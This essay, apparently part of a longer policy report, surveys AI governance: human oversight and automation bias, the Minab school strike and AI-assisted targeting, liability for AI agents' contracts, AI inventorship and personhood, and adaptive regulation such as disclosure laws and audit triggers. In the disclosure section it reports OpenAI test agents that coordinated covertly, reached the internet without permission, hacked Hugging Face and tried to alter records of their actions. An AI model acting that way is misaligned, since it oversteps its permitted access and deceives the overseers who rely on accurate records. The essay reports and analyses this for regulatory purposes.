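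The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company can "need" an automated decision for a contract even when a human could have made the same decision. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticizes the member states' May 2026 draft for moving this clarification into the law's explanatory notes and keeping the "right not to be subject" wording. The member states have since agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the European Parliament must also accept any change.

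### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act allows AI systems to take part in high-risk decisions but requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

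The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although countries can exempt the police and border forces if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

An inspector can check whether a system has a stop button, but it is much less clear how she would check whether a tired loan officer is still aware of his own automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem and says that testing for it will probably be complex.

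Agents make human oversight harder. Specialists distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human over the loop, who sets the objectives and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that all three models were meant for systems that give a person an output to consider. At Anthropic, software checks nearly everything the agents do, and people are mostly over the loop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act seems to have been written for someone much closer to the decision.

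### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world and looked for evidence that oversight rules work. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

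People make mistakes both when they accept an algorithm's output and when they overrule it. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also describes a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors.

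Wrong suggestions can strongly sway doctors who believe they come from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

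A study of future army officers had a more reassuring result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person saw an aircraft for a few seconds, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, and then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public in 9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

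Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task, and so better able to notice bad advice about it. In the practice round, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

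The two experiments differ in a way that may matter for designing oversight. The people identifying aircraft had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion from the start. Requiring a first answer is a practical safeguard for a doctor reading a few dozen scans, but it means a person still has to do all the work, which most companies buy AI agents to avoid.

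More reliable AI may also make people worse at overseeing it. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 of a system's decisions a day, and one in a thousand is wrong. She will see about one mistake a week, and it will look much like the correct decisions. Within a few months, she would probably stop reading carefully.

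Oversight may still be useful in some settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable. But the evidence supports Green's main complaint, that legislators have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. He also thinks human oversight can do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives its makers someone else to blame. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

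### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the death toll at 168 or more. Later reports on the Pentagon's inquiry say about 120 children died. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016.

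American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. They used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps staff choose and rank targets. Kahn and her co-authors report that, before the war, an army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq invasion. This makes targeting far more efficient, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a building is a school.

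The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the military's errors comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to their account, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

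According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials also said that Maven had helped cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered staff cuts, reviewed the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief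 executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The head of Central Command says people kept the final authority, and former officials blame people for feeding Maven old data. They may well be right, but having a human make the final decision did not protect the school. If the anonymous officials are right, staff trusted the software to check the intelligence, while its maker says the software was never meant to do this.

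One test in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is whether people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. Many people were involved at Minab, but reportedly the analyst who knew that the site had changed was not among those choosing targets, who were unaware of the change.

International law is clearer about the responsibility of states than of individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. But convicting an officer would generally require proof of what he knew or intended, and someone who trusted an old database entry may not have known that he was aiming at children.

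### An agent signs a bad contract

Most disputes about AI agents will be over money. Suppose an Irish bakery chain gives an agent access to its email, accounts and electronic signature. The finance manager tells it to cut costs. The agent finds that the chain pays €100,000 a year for refrigerator maintenance, lets that contract lapse, and signs with another company for €80,000.

The agent has met its goal for this year. But the new price rises by 15% every year and the bakery can't leave for five years, so it will pay about €539,000 over that time instead of €500,000. The new company also does poor work. A refrigerator fails, and a customer gets food poisoning from a cream cake.

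The bakery is almost certainly bound by the contract. Lawyers in common-law countries generally treat software as an instrument of whoever uses it. Agency law, which makes a business answerable for what its representatives sign, doesn't cover software because a legal agent has to be a person. Nearly every US state has a law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. An Irish court would probably ask how the deal looked to the maintenance company, which received a signed contract from the bakery's own account. A private instruction to the software not to sign anything above €50,000 would not help the bakery unless the maintenance company knew about it.

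The bakery could argue that the contract was a mistake. Singapore's highest court considered a similar argument in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a trading platform. The judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the winning side's software, found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, and let the trades stand.

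That approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but it works badly for an agent based on a large AI model, because the developers have never heard of the bakery and the finance manager never read the contract. If the maintenance company also used an agent, perhaps no one on either side knew about the 15% clause when the deal was made.

The finance manager probably owes the maintenance company nothing, because she was acting for her employer. Her employer might have a complaint against her, because letting an untested agent sign five-year contracts without a spending limit looks careless. In a few years, though, refusing to use an agent might also look careless.

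The poisoned customer is in the best position because she can claim from the bakery for selling a defective cake without proving that anyone was careless, and the bakery cannot pass the blame to its agent. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026 a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

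The bakery will find it much harder to recover its own €39,000. Companies that sell business software usually cap their liability, often at the past year's fees. If the agent costs €200 a month, the cap would be €2,400, or about 6% of the loss. The underlying model may come from a different company, with which the bakery has no contract. The bakery could sue that developer for negligence, but common-law courts seldom award compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

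American courts sometimes allow claims against the sellers of AI systems. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That case concerned discrimination, though, and the alleged agent was the company, not its software.

### The new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove.

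The directive would not help the bakery, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or lost data. The poisoned customer could in theory sue the agent's maker, but she would have to connect a flaw in the agent to the maintenance company's bad work, and that work to her cake. A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 once agreement looked unlikely.

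US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would require agents that act for consumers on large online platforms to serve the user's interests and would create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Agents could not use customers' data for advertising, and platforms with more than 50 million American users would have to give outside agents access. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that the draft is not a general AI law.

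The draft borrows the idea of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who has to put another person's interests first. This would suit an agent buying a birthday present, where the main danger is that it secretly favours the shop. It suits the bakery's case less well, because that agent was loyal and simply made a bad bargain. Goodman (2026) also points out, in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, that the agent has to be able to tell what the consumer's interests are, and the consumer has to be able to see what the agent is doing. She thinks neither is yet possible, which may be why Warner published a draft for discussion.

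A newer bill concerns AI agents that break into computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called at a Senate hearing on 30 September for tech companies to be liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

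"Recklessly" is hard to apply to an AI agent. In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway, and nobody has a settled way of deciding whether an agent did that. The developer's duty is easier to apply, because a court can look at which tests the company ran and which safeguards it left out. That duty also puts pressure on the company best able to make the agent safer, which the bakery's lawsuit probably would not do.

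### Can a machine be an inventor?

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking patent offices to name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. He has nearly always lost. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. An Australian judge sided with Thaler in 2021, but a higher court overturned the ruling the next year. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions qualify for one.

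Thaler's copyright case was about a picture made by another of his systems. In March 2025 a US appeals court held that an author has to be human. It pointed out that the Copyright Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life and lets the author's heirs inherit it, neither of which makes sense for a machine. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

Thaler insisted in these cases that the machines had worked alone, so the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The British judges remarked that the case might have gone differently if he had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool.

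Under guidance issued in February 2024, the US Patent Office considered whether a person had made a significant contribution to an invention developed with AI, using a test that courts had designed for people who invent something together. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and considers only whether a person conceived the invention, which in patent law means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

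That test is awkward to apply to protein designs like GPT-6.2's. A researcher may ask for a protein that binds to a certain target, but US courts have long held that wanting a molecule with a certain effect is different from conceiving the molecule. If the AI system works out the structure, it is hard to identify a human who had the complete idea first. The researcher might still qualify as the inventor if she changed the design or worked out from the experiments which version would succeed. If she only ran the system, the protein may have no legal inventor and therefore no valid patent.

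In practice, she will probably put her own name on the application. Patent offices rarely investigate who had an idea, and the question usually comes up only if a competitor challenges the patent in court. The rule gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their staff contributed, just when an honest record of who did what would be most useful. It also makes patents on the most automated research the easiest to challenge.

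Whether that is a problem depends on what patents are for. If they exist to reward human ingenuity, there is little reason to grant one to someone who only ran an AI system. But a new drug can need a decade of trials, and investors may not pay for them if anyone can copy the drug, whether a person or an AI system designed it. A legislature could address this directly, for example by giving whoever funds the trials a period of exclusive sales, without requiring a human inventor.

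Most of this does not apply to the mathematical proofs of 2026, because nobody can patent a theorem. Copyright could cover the wording of a proof but not its ideas. For pictures and text, the US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control to be the author, though people can own the parts they write, arrange or substantially change. A Beijing court was more generous in November 2023, recognising a man's copyright in an image because of the choices he made in prompting and adjusting it.

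### Should an AI system be a legal person?

If sometimes no human made an invention or knew what was in a contract, one solution would be to let the AI system itself hold the rights and duties as a legal person. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, whether or not it has a mind. Companies are legal persons, and so is a river in New Zealand. These examples make it less strange than it sounds for Yuval Noah Harari to have asked at Davos whether countries should recognise AI systems as legal persons.

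The practical argument for legal personhood is that an AI agent with its own money and compulsory insurance could compensate its victims even when no human had been careless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots for roughly this reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious argument, that a powerful AI system with its own goals would have more reason to cooperate with people if it could own things and make enforceable deals. Their argument would matter only for systems that are independent in something like the strong sense, and it assumes that these systems would keep to the deals once they no longer needed to.

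More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed a letter against the Parliament's idea in 2018. The obvious objection is that companies would use it to avoid paying. The seller of the bakery's agent could register it as a person with €100 in its account, then tell the bakery to sue the agent. Punishment would also be difficult. Fines deter companies because their owners lose money, and prison deters people, but it isn't clear what would deter a program that can be copied a thousand times, or which of the copies would owe the debt.

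The objections to making AI systems legal persons seem stronger for now. Governments can require the user or the developer to carry insurance, which would compensate victims without creating a new legal person that others could use to avoid liability.

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws also deny it to animals and to parts of the natural environment, so legislators were thinking about rivers and lakes at least as much as about AI.

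Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood may still let a program control a company, which is a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write its rules so that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as its last member. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to addressing it, because it would bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers as well as from being legal persons.

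## Can laws be written to keep up?

A ban on AI systems serving as company directors is easy to write because it doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. Rules about testing or supervising AI systems usually do, and they can be out of date before they take effect. In adaptive regulation, legislators try to avoid this by writing rules that can be revised quickly, or that change automatically, as evidence about a technology comes in. Governments have used most of these techniques in other fields for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

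### Broad principles, with the details left to others

The simplest technique is to write a law in general terms and let a regulator apply it. Since 1938 US law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices without listing them all. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission said the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers. In December 2023 the commission used the 1938 wording to ban the company from using such technology for five years. Congress didn't have to pass a law on facial recognition first, but the order came three years after Rite Aid switched the system off.

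Broad wording also leaves companies unsure what a law requires, and it leaves the final interpretation to judges. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that Congress now has to put more detail into its laws or say explicitly that an agency may supply it.

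A code of practice can supply the detail without a new law. The EU's AI Act describes the duties of companies that make general-purpose models only briefly, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code explaining how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The experts finished in July 2025, after about ten months, far less time than the Act took. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

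The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the underlying duties only a few months ago, so there is little evidence yet of what the code has changed. Chan and colleagues also list the code among the rules that either do not properly cover AI systems used inside the company that built them or do not specify what the company must report about them, a gap that matters for automated research.

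### Expiry dates, reviews and trials

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then repeatedly renewed the power that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and the next expiry date, in June 2015, helped reformers end bulk collection. In March 2020 the power lapsed because Congress couldn't agree on how to renew it.

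The expiry dates therefore had little effect until the public knew what the power was for, and the law eventually lapsed because of a deadlock. An expiry date in an AI law could remove an outdated rule, but it could just as easily remove a useful one, because companies that disliked the law would only have to prevent an agreement to renew it.

A review clause is milder, since it requires someone to re-examine the law but leaves it in force. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses every year. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. The Digital Omnibus showed that this prediction was too pessimistic, at least about postponements.

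Regulatory sandboxes let a company test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a few rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This suggests investors like sandboxes, but it doesn't show whether customers were any safer. Utah has a similar scheme for AI. The office that runs it studied mental health chatbots first, and the state passed a law on them in March 2025.

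A sandbox suits a product that a few hundred people can test. It is less useful for a leading AI model, because the developer may release the model to millions of people at once and may already have used it for months in its own research.

### Laws that wait for a number

Legislators can also agree now on what will happen if a measurement reaches a certain level. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany recommends triggers, which switch a rule on, and sliding scales, which tighten it gradually. He also proposes laws that branch like a decision tree. For example, if AI caused heavy job losses, extra unemployment benefits might start automatically, and if employment grew, workers might get better sick leave instead. Legislators wouldn't have to predict which outcome would occur, and companies would know in advance which rules would apply in each case.

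The United States has had something close to his first example since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high and rising, people who have used up their normal benefits automatically get extra weeks. The usual test compares the current rate with the average for the previous two years. The people who wrote it hadn't anticipated a long slump. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose and stayed high, so it no longer looked high by comparison. States were set to lose the extra weeks, as the test required, while millions of people were still out of work, and in December 2010 Congress had to allow comparison with a longer period.

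AI laws mostly use thresholds to decide which companies they cover. California's SB 53, a safety law signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as training gets more efficient. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

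The bill originally let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). To satisfy opponents, legislators removed that power, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. A state department will now recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

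The 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed was better able to keep up with the technology by itself than the law he signed a year later. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have reset the threshold, and the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to another California Assembly analysis.

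### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private companies to act as regulators. AI developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. The companies would compete to find cheaper or better ways of reaching the outcome, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark hope these companies could hire engineers and change their methods faster than a government agency can.

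California is building a weaker version. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who may not check their own earlier work. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with more expertise as "independent verification organizations". AI companies don't have to hire one, but if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can take an audit into account.

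In November a California agency recommended requiring outside checks of large developers. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set the standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is close to a regulatory market, but the legislature would have to approve the plan.

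But a company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Even a non-profit that takes no payment, such as METR, can feel some of this pressure. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

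A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and their factories then cut pollution. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors too. This may make AI auditors more honest, but they could still misjudge whether a system is safe, because the methods for doing so are much less settled than those for measuring smoke from a chimney.

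### What California and New York make companies disclose

Disclosure laws require less of the government because companies design their own precautions. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, presents disclosure as an answer to the problem of acting too early or too late. Companies reveal what they know, government bodies check it, and legislators use the resulting evidence to write the next law.

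The law's first big case came in July, during a hacking test inside OpenAI. About 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed, and an attack on a company's computers may hurt no one. The November recommendations would remove that condition and cut the usual reporting deadline to 48 hours.

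Legislators tried to list the dangerous incidents in advance and left out one that happened within a year. The attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attacks, so the company may still be held liable. But a lawsuit after a hack can't replace a reporting rule that alerts officials to the next one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds as California's law. The state settled the final text in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 in urgent cases. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every quarter under current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation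 and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $3 million about every 23 minutes, so bad publicity may matter more to it than the fine.

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in January and adds independent audits. Three states can try different versions of the same idea, and legislators can compare the results. But a company may have to report the same incident in different ways and by different deadlines.

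### Reporting how much of the research is automated

None of these laws requires companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring this, because companies use their most advanced systems internally first, when outsiders may not know the systems exist. Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are co-authors, so people at two of the companies that would have to report support the idea.

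They group the information by what officials need to find out:

- **Whether explosive progress is likely.** Companies would report how they divide their research spending and what is holding them back.
- **Whether it has started.** They would report the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how fast their methods are improving.
- **Whether people are still in control.** They would report how they supervise these systems, what important research decisions the systems affect, how the company decides to use them more widely, and what has gone wrong.

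Standard definitions would let officials compare companies, which they can't do now because Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside evaluators could test a system before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that under the state's November plan, companies would report each quarter how much computing power they give to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap the share. He warns that a company could relabel the work unless the law defines AI research carefully.

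### An audit at 25 per cent

A legislature could require every large developer to report each quarter what share of its AI research was at AL4 or above, meaning that AI leads the work and a person at most supervises. A company whose share reached 25% would have 90 days to get an outside audit of how it supervised that work.

Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%, which would have triggered the law. Officials would have had little warning, because the figure was below 1% in February. It was about 20% at the end of June if it rose by the same number of percentage points each month, or about 12% if it grew by the same proportion each month. A quarterly report at that point would have shown a figure well under the limit, and the next would have shown that the company had passed it.

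The audit would then be due around the end of the year. California doesn't have to publish its criteria for designated auditors until May 2027. METR could perhaps do the work without those criteria, but it spent eleven weeks on its recent assessment of Anthropic, so it would struggle to audit several companies in the same quarter.

Because each company would rate its own work, it could also avoid the trigger without changing how it does research. If the roughly 15,000 tasks in Anthropic's sample counted equally, 26% would be 3,900 tasks, and moving 151 of them down to AL3 would bring the company just below 25%. Reasonable people could easily disagree in 151 cases about whether a person had directed the work or only supervised it. The company could also tell its staff to approve more of the AI's steps, which would make the lower rating look justified even if the staff approved every step without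 reading it.

A company could also lower the AI's share by redefining the tasks. Say it divides its research into 100 equal tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If it splits one of the tasks that people lead, such as planning next year's research, into six smaller ones, there are 105 tasks and the AI's share drops to 24.8%, without anyone lying or doing anything differently.

A company that never calculated the share would have nothing to report. The law would therefore burden Anthropic most, because it chose to measure its automation and publish the result. That would give its rivals a reason not to do the same.

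Better drafting could fix much of this. The state could set the method, freeze the task list and weights for a year at a time, and have outsiders re-rate a random sample of the records. It could treat any large developer that failed to provide a usable figure as having passed the threshold, much as SB 1047 included a fallback definition in case the agency was late. It could also collect a second measure that doesn't depend on who led the work. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help people follow the pace of progress. An inspector would have good reason to visit a company whose models suddenly improved twice as fast while its reported automation stayed at 20%.

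Lowering the trigger would help less than it seems. At Anthropic's pace, going from 10% to 25% would have taken between seven weeks and three and a half months, which isn't long enough to create a profession of AI auditors. It would be safer to audit every developer above a certain size from the start and use the automation figure to set how deep the audit goes. Companies could still easily manipulate the figure, but doing so would get them a lighter audit instead of none.

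### Can AI help governments keep up?

If AI lets companies move faster, governments might use it to do the same. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to revise its regulations, and its former lieutenant governor says this removed 2.2 million words. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would regularly suggest changes to its laws and speed up legislation by as much as 70%.

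Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe these cases in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law*. They doubt that AI will make lawmaking much faster, because people still have to negotiate and agree on a law, which takes much longer than writing the text. The timeline of the EU's high-risk rules supports their view, since the final text, votes and publication took only eight of the 80 months. Even if AI had cut that stage by 70%, the rules would have arrived less than six months sooner.

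AI may help more after a law passes, the stage that took up half of those 80 months. It could draft technical standards, compare hundreds of safety reports or search a company's records for incidents it hadn't disclosed. Without such tools, an office with a few dozen inspectors couldn't examine the records of agents that make hundreds of decisions a second.

Faster enforcement also spreads mistakes faster. From 2015 Australia used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It often averaged a person's yearly income over the whole year, so someone who had worked for only six months could appear to have been earning while on benefits. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing, before conceding in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but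 an AI inspector could make similar errors just as widely. A company or citizen accused on the basis of its findings would need to see the evidence and reach an official with the power to drop the case.

Sanders and Schneier worry more about who directs the AI. A lobbyist could use it to hide hundreds of small exceptions in a long bill, each worth a lot to one client and very hard for anyone else to notice. Opponents could use AI to look for them if they had enough time before the vote. Sanders and Schneier think the Brazilian councillor should have said that ChatGPT wrote his bill. That seems right, though he was as responsible for the text as if a human assistant had written it.

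### Who gains power when rules are flexible?

The general objection to adaptive regulation is that each technique moves some decisions from elected legislators to people voters can't remove, such as agency staff and those who write companies' safety frameworks. These people may also work closely together. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. They may all be doing honest work, but the public has little chance of following arguments within such a small group.

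Flexible rules can also be secret. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI systems but didn't publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow automated research, warn that a government could use badly designed powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

One reply is that detailed, rigid laws don't keep power in the legislature either. When no law covered a model like Fable, officials used export controls and a private letter. Where officials do nothing, the companies decide. Legislatures are open to pressure too. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

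Legislators can delegate some decisions and keep others. For example, they can decide which harms are unacceptable and let an agency adjust the threshold that triggers an audit. They can also require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies challenge them in court. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold in the AI Act, but Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months. The US can't copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law.

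The objection is therefore strong against secret criteria and safety frameworks that only the company checks, but much weaker against a published threshold that an agency may adjust within limits. Keeping every such decision in the legislature also causes delays, and California may soon face one. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Only a two-thirds majority in both houses could make it take effect immediately.

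## Should governments act now, wait, or slow the technology?

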